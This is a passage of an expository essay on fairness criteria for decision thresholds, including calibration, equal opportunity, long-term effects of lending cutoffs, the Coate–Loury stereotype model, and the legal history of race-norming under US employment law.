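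Another response is to question the one criterion that passes Hedden's test. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that people do not usually regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary decisions such as hiring, and that algorithms should not be judged differently. If so, there is less initial reason to prefer calibration to equal error rates. Calibration also depends on which groups one checks. A score can be calibrated for women and for Black people but not for Black women. No imperfect score could be calibrated in every conceivable group, because one such group is the people who will repay, and a score calibrated for them would have to give each of them a 100% chance of repaying.

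These objections weaken the case for calibration as a moral requirement, but not the practical case for it.

### Who should bear the uncertainty?

The main argument for equal opportunity concerns the reliable borrowers whom the bank refuses only because it cannot identify them. Hardt and colleagues say their criteria shift the burden of this uncertainty from the protected group to the decision maker. A bank that must give reliable borrowers in both groups the same chance of a loan bears the losses from its own poor predictions, instead of passing them on to the group it predicts badly.

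Long thinks this argument draws its appeal from a different kind of case. Suppose the organisers of a caving trip know that 50 men and 100 women are short enough to take part, but have only 120 places. A fair lottery would give everyone the same 20% chance of missing out, and it would clearly be unfair to give the men a higher chance. But a bank does not know which applicants are reliable, so it cannot hold a lottery among the reliable ones. It can equalise their chances only by changing the thresholds, which also affects people who will default.

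This reply does not fully answer Hardt and colleagues, because a bank has some control over what it knows. If it has poorer records for one group, reliable borrowers in that group can complain that it has made less effort to recognise them. The complaint is strongest in a case like group C's, unless the scores are uninformative for a reason that no lender could fix, such as short credit histories.

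Equal opportunity also does not guarantee that the bank bears the burden. With a single cutoff of 0.5, the bank refuses 320 reliable borrowers, 120 in group A and 200 in group B. The most accurate equal-opportunity rule refuses 470, because another 150 reliable borrowers in group A lose their loans. If the bank raises group B's approval rate for reliable borrowers to match group A's, it refuses only about 209 of them, but it makes about 167 more loans that will not be repaid. Only this policy puts the burden mainly on the bank, and a bank that maximises accuracy would not choose it.

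### What unequal errors may reveal

Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that supporters of calibration and supporters of equal error rates are answering different questions. Whether a score is equally accurate for two groups affects what we should believe about the people in them. Fairness usually concerns how we treat those people, which also depends on the harm that mistakes cause.

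A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial, where convicting an innocent person is a very serious mistake. In a civil trial, the same juror should find John liable, because mistakes in either direction are about equally bad. Hellman also imagines an exam that measures women's knowledge better than men's. To judge whether it is unfair to men, we would need to know whether it gives them grades that are too low, too high, or simply less reliable.

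Hellman looks at the balance between the two kinds of mistake. In ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, which Long reproduces, 44.9% of Black defendants who were not rearrested had a high-risk label, and 28.0% of those who were rearrested had a low-risk label. For white defendants, the figures were 23.5% and 47.7%. The first rate is 1.6 times the second for Black defendants and 0.5 times the second for white defendants. It looks as though the court is more willing to detain harmless people if they are Black.

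A single threshold can produce this pattern because of infra-marginality, even when the court gives the mistakes the same weight for everyone. In Hedden's rooms, the ratios are 3 and 1. Hellman can accept this because the article treats a difference in the ratios as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness itself. The difference may show that the data are biased or that a decision will add to an earlier injustice.

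Hellman's preferred remedy is to make the predictions more accurate, if necessary by using race to decide how much weight to give other facts. This would often narrow the gap in error rates. Her argument does not support moving the thresholds once the score is as accurate as possible, unless an earlier injustice gives a separate reason to.

### Repairing past injustice

Past injustice is a different reason to lower group B's cutoff. The group's members may score lower because, for instance, employers discriminated against them and left them with smaller savings. The bank's scores would still be accurate, since people with smaller savings are less likely to repay. But by refusing them loans, the bank would make them suffer again for how employers treated them.

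This argument seems to justify some help for group B, but it does not by itself justify demographic parity. Suppose that, without the discrimination, 200 of the 300 people in group B who score 0.4 would have scored 0.6. At a cutoff of 0.5, the bank would then have lent to 50% of group B instead of 30%, compared with 60% of group A, so the discrimination accounts for 20 of the 30 percentage points between the groups. A bank that wanted to undo this effect would aim to accept 50% of group B, while demographic parity would require it to match group A's 60%. The two aims would coincide if discrimination explained the whole gap, but the bank cannot determine from error rates or acceptance rates how much of the gap it explains.

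The bank also could not tell which 200 people had lost out. If it lowered the cutoff for everyone in group B, some new loans would go to people discrimination had not affected, and others who had suffered more would still score too low.

Hedden argues that other policies may be better suited to dealing with injustice than different thresholds, and compares the problem to charging drivers to enter a city at busy times. The charge may place a heavy burden on poor people. The city could exempt them, but it might do better to charge everyone and cut taxes for low earners, which would reduce both traffic and inequality. In the same way, a government could keep an accurate lending rule and deal with injustice through reparations or taxes. Hedden concedes that these policies may be politically impossible and that a company cannot enact them. A bank can change only its own rules, so it may have a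 good reason to lower a threshold even though a better remedy exists in principle.

### Levelling down

The most accurate equal-opportunity rule is hard to defend as a way of helping group B, because it only takes loans away from group A. Reliable borrowers in group B are no more likely to get a loan than before.

Someone who values equality for its own sake could reply that the result is better in one respect. A loss to one group can also help the other. For example, if both groups are bidding for the same houses, fewer loans to group A may make it easier for group B to buy. But neither reply applies to most of the reasons people give for equal opportunity, which concern reliable borrowers who cannot get a loan.

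*Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) makes a similar objection to the method of Hardt and colleagues. It argues that enforcing a parity measure often fails to produce the fair distribution of outcomes that motivated it, and can harm the people it was meant to help.

Levelling down is less of a problem when the number of places is fixed. Suppose the bank has to make exactly 900 loans, the number it makes at the 0.5 cutoff. To equalise true positive rates, it must move about 132 loans from people in group A who score 0.6 to people in group B who score 0.4. Both groups then have a rate of 63.2%, and about 594 of the loans will be repaid instead of 620. Group B gains as many loans as group A loses, so the objection becomes whether it is fair to take a loan from someone who is more likely to repay and give it to someone who is less likely to.

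### A minimum rate for every group

One fix is to require a minimum rate in each group instead of equal rates. Suppose the bank must lend to at least 60% of the reliable borrowers in each group. Group A's rate is already 77.8%. To raise group B's rate from 50% to 60%, the bank lends to 100 more people who score 0.4, of whom 40 will repay. Nobody in group A loses a loan, and the bank still gets 69% of its decisions right, compared with 67.5% under the most accurate equal-opportunity rule.

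The bank cannot meet a minimum by refusing people in group A, so it no longer has a reason to level down. The equivalent for a court would be a maximum false positive rate, which would limit the share of each group's harmless members who are detained.

A minimum rate does not meet every objection to separate thresholds. The bank still lends to some people in group B who score 0.4 and refuses all 200 people in group A with the same score. The minimum rate also leaves a gap of 17.8 points between the groups, which someone who cares about equality may find too large. If the bank can make only 900 loans, the extra 100 have to come from group A, whose true positive rate falls to 66.7%.

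The minimum also needs a justification. In the example, a 50% requirement would change nothing, while an 80% requirement would force the bank to lend to more people in both groups. Of the 100 new borrowers, 60 would default, which may leave them worse off than if the bank had refused them, so the number of loans is an imperfect measure of how much the policy helps.

### Weighing the outcomes directly

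A decision maker could compare how each policy affects people's lives instead of using parity measures. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues support this consequentialist approach with examples in which common fairness constraints leave people in every group worse off.

One of them concerns diabetes screening. If doctors screen everyone whose risk is above 1.5%, they miss 1.7% of White patients with diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients with it. They could bring both rates to 0.7% by screening White patients above a 0.9% risk and Asian patients above a 2.5% risk. With the costs and benefits used earlier, an Asian patient with a 2.4% risk would lose a screening worth $68, and a White patient with a 1% risk would get one that costs $30 more than it is worth. On average, the change harms the people it affects in both groups, so it is worse than levelling down.

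When money is short, a policy that helps one group usually disadvantages the other. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulate a city that offers people free rides to court, because those who miss a hearing may go to jail. The city has $10,000 to spend, and 5,000 Black and 5,000 White residents have court dates. Black residents live farther from the courthouse on average, as they do in Boston, so their rides cost more. If the city maximises attendance, the rides get 730 more people to court, but only about 30% of the rides go to Black residents. If it gives half the rides to Black residents, the increase falls to 710.

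Chohlas-Wood and colleagues do not think either policy is the correct one. The city has to decide whether dividing the rides equally is worth 20 missed hearings. A parity rule would settle that question automatically and hide the missed hearings, while a rule that only maximised attendance would also settle it, by giving equality no weight.

The same approach can justify different thresholds. Suppose a charity runs the bank and gives good and bad loans equal weight in group A, so its cutoff there is 0.5. If it thinks a good loan does 50% more good in group B, because people there have less money, its cutoff for group B is 1/(1.5 + 1), or 0.4. If it gave good loans in group B slightly more weight than that, it would lend to everyone in the group who scores 0.4, and group B's true positive rate would be 80%, above group A's 77.8%. The charity would have no reason to remove this gap, since it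 chose the thresholds based on how much good the loans do.

Choosing the weights is difficult because people disagree about how to compare a missed hearing with an unequal division of rides, or a day in jail with a crime. A decision maker can also choose weights that suit its own interests. Parity measures are easier for outsiders to check, which is an advantage when they do not trust the bank or the court. An applicant in group A who has as little money as anyone in group B, for example, may have a fair complaint even about a policy with the best overall results.

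Pichler, Romanelli and Piantanida (2025), in *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness*, propose a compromise that equalises each group's average benefit instead of its acceptance rate. In their invented data, two groups have the same chance of qualifying for a loan, but members of one ask for $50,000 more. Equalized odds gives that group $25,384 more in average funding, a wider gap than with no correction. Their method removes the gap and lowers accuracy by less than one point.

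This shows that an error rate may be a poor guide to what people receive. But it is debatable whether the original gap was unfair, since one group asked for larger loans. Equal average benefits are still a form of parity, and the bank could achieve them by making the better-off group worse off.

### What people think is fair

*Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether people want equal results when groups differ. The researchers asked 85 people about an imaginary hospital that uses AI to detect cancer in patients of two races, A and B. Each of the 28 questions gave different information about how accurate a model was when trained on one race alone and how much training data there was for each race. Participants then rated the fairness of three final models from 1 to 7.

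In one question, the separate models were 88% accurate for Race A and 78% accurate for Race B. The final models to rate were:

| Final model | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
| Equal, at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Unequal, as in the separate models | 88% | 78% |

When the separate models were equally accurate, participants rated the two equal options as fairer than the unequal one. When the models differed in accuracy by ten points, the unequal option had the highest average rating. Its lead was statistically significant over equality at the average, but less certain over equality at the higher level.

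The apparent cause of the gap also affected participants' ratings. When Race A had better results and three or 20 times as much data, the ratings of the three options did not differ significantly. When Race A had worse results despite having more data, participants rated the unequal option significantly higher in three of four comparisons. Tong and colleagues suggest that people accept a gap more readily when it seems to come from a harder task than when it may come from unbalanced data.

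The study is only indirect evidence about thresholds, because Tong and colleagues varied the accuracy of the models and not the patients' risk or the cutoff for treatment. They also recruited an unusual group of participants, through a university's electrical engineering and computer science department, student housing and data science groups on LinkedIn, and 52 of the 85 rated their knowledge of machine learning as above average. Another 295 people began the survey but did not finish it or failed the checks on their answers.

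Participants tended to rate 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B as fairer than 88% for both. This result is particularly hard to interpret because the equal option is better for Race B and no worse for Race A. Tong and colleagues think people may have used the separate models as a reference point. If so, the ratings may reflect what participants expected the final model to achieve more than which results they would choose for patients.

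## Do lower thresholds help the group in the long run?

A borrower who repays a loan builds a better credit record and will find the next loan easier to get, while one who defaults may struggle to borrow for years. Comparisons of profit or accuracy at a single moment don't measure these later effects. If the lender with a cutoff of 0.7 lowers it to 0.5 for group B, 200 more people get loans, of whom 120 repay and 80 default. Whether group B is better off afterwards depends on how much the 120 gain and how much the 80 lose.

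### The outcome curve

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) model one round of this process in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. A borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after a default, and people whom the bank refuses keep the score they had. In their simulations, repayment adds 75 points and a default takes away 150, on a scale from 300 to 850. A borrower who will repay with probability p can then expect a change of

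75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150,

which is positive only if p is above two-thirds.

The table applies this to group B, and to the case where a borrower lost only 75 points for a default. Each figure is the average change over all 1,000 members, including those without loans.

| Who gets a loan in B | Acceptance rate | Default costs 150 points | Default costs 75 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0 | 0 |
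| Scores of 0.8 | 10% | +3 | +4.5 |
| Scores of 0.6 and above | 30% | 0 | +7.5 |
| Scores of 0.4 and above | 60% | −18 | +3 |
| Everyone | 100% | −60 | −15 |

Liu and colleagues call the graph of these figures the outcome curve. It rises because the bank starts with the people most likely to repay, peaks when the next borrower can expect no gain, and then falls. The group's average score rises while the curve is above zero, stays the same where it crosses zero, and falls beyond that point. They call this fall active harm. They also define relative harm, in which the group does worse than it would have under the bank's most profitable rule, even if its average score still rises.

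With a single cutoff of 0.7, the lender accepts 10% of group B. Accepting 30% to reach demographic parity lowers the group's average gain from 3 points to zero if borrowers lose 150 points for a default, but raises it from 4.5 points to 7.5 if they lose 75. To equalise true positive rates instead, the lender would accept about 163 of the 200 people who score 0.6, and group B's average gain would be about 0.6 points with the 150-point penalty.

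Liu and colleagues prove that the most profitable rule never causes a decline if every profitable loan also raises the borrower's expected score. This condition is plausible for loans, because a bank that can lose the whole sum but earn only the interest has reason to lend cautiously. Both parity measures can produce improvement, stagnation or decline. The risk of decline is greatest when the disadvantaged group is small, because its cutoff then moves furthest.

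Neither demographic parity nor equal opportunity is always safer for the disadvantaged group. If the two groups' score distributions have the same shape but one group's scores are lower, demographic parity can cause a decline under conditions where equal opportunity causes an improvement. In other cases the reverse happens. Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group if that group's scores vary so much that its reliable borrowers already get loans more often than the other group's.

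### What the credit-score simulation found

Liu and colleagues simulated two lenders using the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had studied, but only for Black and white borrowers. One lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment. The other loses ten times as much and breaks even at about 91%.

For the first lender, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity did not lower it and had nearly the same effect as the most profitable rule. For the more cautious lender, neither criterion caused a decline, because even the higher acceptance rate required by parity was below the level at which the group's average score would start to fall.

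The scores and repayment rates are real, but the changes of 75 and 150 points are assumptions, and the table for group B shows how much the results depend on them. Borrowers also have more at stake than their credit scores. The simulation is good evidence that parity can harm the group it is meant to help, but weak evidence that it did or would harm Black borrowers in America.

The case for a lower cutoff is stronger if the score underestimates how likely a group is to repay. If people in group B who score 0.6 would repay 70% of the time, they would gain an average of 7.5 points from a loan, even with the larger penalty. Liu and colleagues prove that a bank that makes this error lends too little to the group, which widens the range of cases in which parity helps.

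They also suggest dropping parity and choosing the cutoff that raises the disadvantaged group's average score most, within a limit on lost profit. With the smaller penalty and a limit of $20,000, the lender would accept everyone in group B who scores 0.6 or above. With the larger penalty, it would make no extra loans. This method does not use group A's results, but the lender needs to know how loans affect borrowers, which is harder to learn than who repays.

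### Can the lender gain as well?

A lender also learns from lending to a marginal applicant. Suppose the lender gains $300 if a loan is repaid and loses $700 if it isn't, so it breaks even on an applicant with a 70% chance of repaying. If the applicant repays, that chance rises to 80%, and the next loan has an expected profit of $100. If the applicant defaults, the chance falls to 50%, and the lender refuses the next application. The first loan breaks even on average and brings an expected later profit of $70, so the lender can gain by setting its threshold slightly below 70%.

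*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves a general version of this. It measures fairness by the rejection rate of the worse-off group, so a fairer policy never raises anyone's cutoff. If lending to applicants at the break-even point makes them better prospects for the lender than refusing them would, then once scores have changed, some fairer policy is at least as good as the most profitable single-round policy for both the lender and the worse-off group, and better for one of them.

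In their simulation with American credit scores, the lender's best single-round cutoff for Black applicants was about 655. When repayment added 75 points to a borrower's score, fairer policies did better on these terms as long as the cutoff stayed above about 580. When repayment added only 37.5 points, that limit was about 620. A policy that narrowed the gap partly by raising the cutoff for white applicants did not help the lender, because it turned away many good future customers.

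Two assumptions in the simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues favour the lower cutoff. The first is that the lender's results count only after scores have changed, which leaves out losses on the first round of loans. Those losses are tiny just below the break-even point but could be large after the cutoff is lowered by 75 points. The second is that a refusal lowers an applicant's score by 50 points. A loan therefore gives a higher expected score than a refusal to anyone with more than a 44% chance of repaying, compared with 67% under the assumptions of Liu and colleagues.

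Accuracy can be a misleading guide to these effects. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which scores could fall after a default but never rise. Lowering the cutoff for Black applicants made them less likely to repay later, yet the lender's decisions became more accurate because it could easily and correctly refuse people who had defaulted.

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, study how decisions change people's scores over many rounds. They define fairness as a small gap between the groups' average scores after the decisions. Achieving this in one round can cost a lender nearly all its profit, even if the groups start out almost identical. Over many rounds, the lender can lend to everyone whose score a loan is expected to raise, including people on whom it loses money at first. Their scores climb towards the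 maximum, the gap shrinks, and the early losses become negligible relative to total profit.

The proof depends on demanding conditions. One version assumes that every person chosen for investment is very unlikely to fail. A loan can be unprofitable at such a low failure rate only if a default costs the lender many times what a repayment earns. The other version assumes that each person gets several chances before their score changes. In both, the lender never lends to people whose scores it expects to fall, so any gap due to them remains. In Jabbari and Wang's simulation of a million people over 100 rounds, which did not meet all these conditions, the investment policy still earned more than the alternatives and narrowed the gap.

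Other recent papers differ on what a lender should try to equalise. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) proposes that each group should gain equally in qualifications on average. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) requires a chosen measure of fairness to hold at every step, while the decisions move the population towards states where fairness requires giving up less. According to *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025), chance and social networks can make groups diverge even when every decision is fair and based on merit.

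### Stereotypes that make themselves true

In the lending models, people change only after the decision. But people may also change before it, because the cutoff affects whether preparing to meet it is worthwhile. Coate and Loury (1993) study this in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, using two equally able groups of workers.

Each worker decides whether to train for a better job. Employers cannot see who has trained, but they see a test result and know each worker's group. They promote everyone above a standard s, which may differ by group. If F_u(s) and F_q(s) are the shares of untrained and trained workers who fall below the standard, and promotion is worth w, then training is worth

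w × [F_u(s) − F_q(s)].

Workers train if the value of training exceeds its cost to them. That value is low when the standard for promotion is very high, because hardly anyone gets promoted, and when the standard is very low, because people get promoted without training.

This is one of Coate and Loury's examples with convenient numbers. Workers' training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and promotion is worth 0.7 to each worker. Of the trained workers, 70% pass the test and 30% get an unclear result. Of the untrained, 80% fail and 20% get an unclear result. An employer gains 2 by promoting a trained worker and loses 3 by promoting an untrained one, so it promotes anyone who is at least 60% likely to have trained. Someone with an unclear result meets that threshold only if at least half of their group trains.

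If employers trust a group, its trained workers are certain of promotion and its untrained workers have a 20% chance. Training is then worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so 56% of the group trains and the trust is justified. If employers distrust the group, they promote only workers who pass. Training is then worth 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so 49% trains and the distrust is justified. Two identical groups can therefore stay unequal indefinitely. The stereotype is sustained by a single threshold, because employers require a 60% *probability* that a worker has trained, whichever group the worker belongs to.

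A single test standard would give both groups the same reason to train. Coate and Loury argue that a regulator usually cannot enforce such a standard, because it sees who got promoted but not everything the employer knew. They therefore consider a rule that requires equal promotion rates, which is demographic parity.

### When parity ends the stereotype

Suppose the distrusted group is 5% of the workforce. The cheapest way for employers to comply is to keep the majority's standard unchanged and promote more minority workers, including some who fail the test. This makes training less valuable to minority workers, so fewer of them train, and employers must promote even more who fail. The table shows where the process settles.

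| | Majority | Minority before the rule | Minority after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who train | 56% | 49% | 44% |
| Chance of promotion if trained | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Chance of promotion if untrained | 20% | 0% | 37% |
| Share promoted | 64.8% | 34.3% | 64.8% |

Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium. The rule helps minority workers in that they are much more likely to get promoted than before. But employers now have better grounds for their low opinion of the group, and the gains would disappear if the rule ended. Both groups could in principle train at 56%, but that outcome is unstable because even slight doubt about the minority would start the decline again.

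Now suppose promotion is worth 0.6, and employers give a group the benefit of the doubt once 45% of its members train. Before the rule, 48% of the majority and 42% of the minority train. After the rule takes effect, the minority's share rises to 48%. Because this is above 45%, the regulator can then remove the rule and employers will continue to treat both groups alike.

The stereotype must end if a lower standard always leads to more promotions *after* workers have adjusted their training. Two groups with equal promotion rates must then face the same standard, so they train at the same rate. According to Coate and Loury, this condition is likely to hold if the test reveals little about who has trained, or if training is a poor investment for the average worker even under the best incentives. In the example, training costs 0.5 on average and is worth at most 0.56 in the first case and 0.48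 in the second. Equality does not necessarily benefit everyone, since employers may end up trusting neither group.

Paying minority workers a bonus when they win promotion is usually a safer remedy, because it makes training more valuable whatever standard employers set. Paying employers to promote them lowers the standard and can backfire, as a quota can. But a bonus has no effect if employers promote nobody from a group, and Coate and Loury think a parity rule may then be the only way to make progress. The stereotype also depends on how workers are paid, and the unequal equilibrium could disappear if workers could post a bond that they forfeited when they proved unqualified.

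Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, likewise find that demographic parity can bring groups to equality over time, but possibly at a lower level of qualifications. It can even prevent equality between groups that would have become equal without it.

### What people have done in experiments

Laboratory experiments are more encouraging than the theory. In *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007) easily reproduced the outcome in which the stereotype ends. They could not reproduce the patronising outcome because participants invested more than the model predicts, which they attribute to a certainty effect, the tendency to overvalue a guaranteed result. In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018) found that subsidising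 firms to hire workers from the disfavoured group practically eliminated discrimination, whatever the subsidy's size or duration. Training for a career is a much bigger decision than any made in a laboratory, so real workers may respond differently.

None of these models, simulations or experiments follows real people who got a loan or a job because of a lower cutoff. To find out whether the loan or job helped them, a study would have to compare them with similar people who were refused, and follow both groups for several years. Comparing their performance with everyone else's would not be enough, because a lower cutoff lets in people with lower scores.

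Even that comparison would not measure the effect Coate and Loury describe. A lower cutoff changes the incentives of everyone in the group, including people who never apply, so a study would also need to measure how much the whole group trained before and after the change.

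## Are group-specific thresholds legal in the United States?

American employment offices used group-specific thresholds on a large scale in the 1980s, until Congress banned them. Today, an employer that sets different cutoffs by race on a job test generally breaks federal law, as does a public university or bank that uses race-specific cutoffs. The main exceptions are sex-specific fitness tests and a shrinking class of loan programmes. Legal scholars disagree about how far the bans apply when a predictive model produces the scores.

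### Grading job seekers within their own race

By 1980, the US Employment Service, part of the Department of Labor, had concluded that its General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) could help predict performance in almost any job. *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (Gottfredson, 1994) describes the obstacle to using it. Black applicants scored about one standard deviation below white applicants on average, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below. An employer who hired by test score would hire few people from either group and might be sued for discrimination.

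From 1981, the Service therefore had state employment offices convert each score into a percentile within the applicant's own group (Black, Hispanic or other). For many skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 put a Black applicant at the 79th percentile, a Hispanic applicant at the 62nd and anyone else at the 38th. The offices then sent employers the applicants with the highest percentiles. People later called this race-norming.

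A single cutoff on these percentiles is equivalent to separate cutoffs on the raw scores. In another family of jobs, a Black applicant needed a raw score of 283 to reach the 70th percentile and a white applicant needed 327, according to *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a chapter of a 1989 National Academies report on the test. The offices aimed to refer the same share of each group, which is demographic parity.

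The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials to Spend $6 Million on Study of Controversial Job Test* reported in December 1991 that about 30 state agencies used the test to evaluate some 600,000 applicants a year. Few applicants knew about the conversion. Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991) describes a man named Holman who took the test in Virginia in 1989. According to a handout he received, a score of 50 meant he had beaten 49% of test takers nationwide, but the score compared him only with his own group.

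When the Department of Justice learned of the practice, it threatened to sue. In 1986 the two departments agreed that the Employment Service would stop expanding the system until a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had reviewed it.

### The committee's argument about errors

The committee defended adjusted scores in 1989 with an argument much like the modern case for equal opportunity. It found that the GATB did not underestimate how well Black applicants would perform, so the test was not biased against them in the usual technical sense. But the test was a weak predictor, with a correlation of about 0.3 between scores and supervisors' ratings. A weak test rejects many people who would have done the job well, most of them low scorers. A group with lower average scores therefore has more of its good workers rejected.

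The committee illustrated this with 91 white and 45 Black carpenters who already had jobs. It used arbitrary cutoffs to divide them into good and poor workers, and into those who passed and failed the test. The last column of the table comes from Gottfredson, who simulated an adjustment that gave good Black carpenters about the same chance of passing as good white ones.

| | White | Black | Black, adjusted scores |
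|---|---|---|---|
| Good workers who pass (TPR) | 60 of 71 (85%) | 8 of 16 (50%) | 14 of 16 (88%) |
| Poor workers who pass (FPR) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 5 of 29 (17%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| People who pass and are good workers (PPV) | 60 of 69 (87%) | 8 of 13 (62%) | 14 of 31 (45%) |

The committee knew that a single cutoff was unfair to good Black carpenters by the measure in the first row and lenient towards Black carpenters by the measure in the third. The committee chose the first measure because it thought that a test's shortcomings should not fall hardest on groups already burdened by discrimination.

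It also worked out how large the adjustment should be. Suppose two groups' average scores differ by m, and scores have a correlation of r with performance, with both measured in standard deviations. If the test predicts equally well for both groups, the lower-scoring group's average performance will be only rm lower. A performance gap of that size accounts for r × rm of the gap in scores. Among people who perform equally well, the group therefore still scores lower by

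m − r²m = (1 − r²)m.

Adding this amount to the group's scores gives people who perform equally well the same average score. With a correlation of 0.3, it closes 91% of the gap, so it hardly differs from within-group percentiles, which close all of it. With a correlation of 0.9, it would close only 19%.

The loss in performance was modest by the committee's estimates. If employers saw the top 20% of white applicants, they would see 4% of Black applicants under raw-score ranking and 20% under within-group scoring. Within-group scoring would lower the correlation between scores and performance from 0.22 to 0.20, losing about a tenth of what the test added to expected performance. If the test overestimated Black applicants' performance, as some data suggested, the loss would be about a fifth. The committee considered the loss trivial for an employer who hires one applicant in three, but more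 serious for one who can choose among ten or twenty.

Gottfredson objects that the adjustment raised the scores of all Black and Hispanic applicants and nobody else, although the test rejects good workers with low scores in every group. Because offices referred people from the top down, the adjustment mostly helped minority applicants who already scored fairly well, not the low scorers whose rejection was supposed to justify it. Gottfredson also points out that dividing workers into good and poor hides differences within each category, since good white workers tended to outperform good Black ones.

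The first objection convincingly criticizes how well the adjustment reached the people it was meant to help. It does not refute the committee's claim about groups, because a good Black carpenter was still less likely to pass than a good white one. The carpenter data are also weak evidence for either side, because the carpenters were employees, not applicants, and the figure for good Black workers is based on 16 people.

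The committee suggested a compromise that would avoid taking referrals away from anyone. An office would rank applicants twice, by raw score and by within-group score, and refer everyone who reached the top of either list. In the committee's example, with four places on each list, the office would refer six people. This would move the difficult choice among applicants from the office to the employer.

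### What Congress banned

The disagreement between the two departments reflected two ideas of equality. *Issues in Equity and Law*, another chapter of the National Academies' 1989 report, describes the view of Wm. Bradford Reynolds, who led the Justice Department's civil rights division. He believed the Constitution forbids classifying people by race, whether to harm a group or to help it. Others, including Burke Marshall, who had held the same post in the 1960s, distinguished classifications that exclude a group from those that bring it into the mainstream.

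Congress sided with Reynolds on job tests. President George H. W. Bush vetoed a civil rights bill in 1990 because he thought it would lead to quotas, and race-norming then became a major issue in negotiations over a second bill. Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 amended Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work. Title VII now makes it unlawful to adjust scores or "use different cutoff scores" on "employment related tests" because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (U.S. Code, *§ 2000e–2*).

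Courts have applied the ban on race-norming to more than percentile scores. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent, 2020) cites a 2001 ruling that adding ten points to every Black candidate's score, or equalising the groups' averages, would be race-norming. In 2006 another court held that the city of Shreveport had used different cutoffs when it separated exam results by race and sex.

The ban covers corrections that would make a job test more accurate as well as those meant to produce parity. Bent imagines a city that promotes firefighters to captain using a written exam and a practical exam. The written exam predicts success well for white candidates, and the practical exam does so for other candidates. The city may not weight the exams differently by race, even though doing so would help it choose better captains. Likewise, an employer whose test underestimated group F could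 not lower that group's cutoff to hold everyone to the same standard of expected performance.

Bent argues that the ban does not apply to most predictive models. The ban's text mentions only tests, while neighbouring parts of Title VII refer to any "employment practice", and the debates in Congress were about ability tests like the GATB. On this reading, an employer with a valid affirmative action plan could interview white applicants with a school grade average of at least 3.0 and minority applicants with at least 2.75, because a grade average is not an employment test. A model that predicts performance from work history would not be a test either.

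This reading of the words is reasonable, but it would give employers an odd incentive to replace a simple test with a model that does the same job. It is also harder to apply to software that scores candidates' answers to questions or their performance in a game, because such software looks very much like a test.

Even if Bent is right, the employer must still comply with Title VII's general ban on treating people differently because of race or sex. Bent relies on two Supreme Court rulings, from 1979 and 1987, that allow a voluntary affirmative action plan to correct a clear imbalance in a workforce. The plan must not unnecessarily restrict other workers' interests, and the employer may use it to reach a balance but not to maintain one. Bent thinks most fairness constraints could meet these conditions, but strict demographic parity might need a time limit. He wrote before the Supreme Court's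 2023 ruling on university admissions, and relying on the older cases would now be riskier for an employer.

### Caught between two kinds of liability

Title VII also restricts single thresholds. If a neutral practice has a disparate impact on a protected group, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the employer can lose if it refuses to adopt a suitable alternative with less impact. Under a separate provision, Title VII does not require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance.

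As a rule of thumb, federal guidelines treat a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Suppose an employer's test gives groups A and B the same scores as the bank's model does. A cutoff of 0.5 accepts 30% of group B and 60% of group A, a ratio of one-half. Raising the cutoff to 0.7 lowers the ratio to one-third, and lowering it to 0.3 raises the ratio only to three-quarters. No useful single cutoff reaches four-fifths, and section 106 forbids the separate cutoffs that easily would.

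Gottfredson describes this as a legal bind, in which an employer can often avoid disparate impact only by treating people differently by race. The employer can also defend the test by showing that it predicts performance, or look for one that predicts equally well with a smaller gap between groups. If the test is valid and no such alternative exists, the law allows the unequal results.

An employer that tries to avoid liability for disparate impact can become liable for disparate treatment, as happened in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam, and the results would have left no Black candidate eligible for the open positions. Fearing a disparate-impact suit, the city discarded the results. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment of the candidates who had done well. An employer may discard results for this reason only if it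 has strong evidence that keeping them would make it liable for disparate impact.

Under the ruling, the timing of any change matters. A city that redesigns its exam before anyone takes it has not taken a promotion away from a particular person, whereas moving the cutoffs after seeing the results is much closer to what New Haven did.

*Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) made it easier for members of majority groups to sue for employment discrimination. Ames, a heterosexual woman, said her employer had favored gay colleagues over her. Some courts had required majority-group plaintiffs to produce extra evidence that their employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this requirement. The ruling changes little for separate thresholds, because a written policy with two cutoffs is already direct evidence of different treatment.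 It matters more when an employer's use of race or sex is hidden in the design of a model.

### Push-ups

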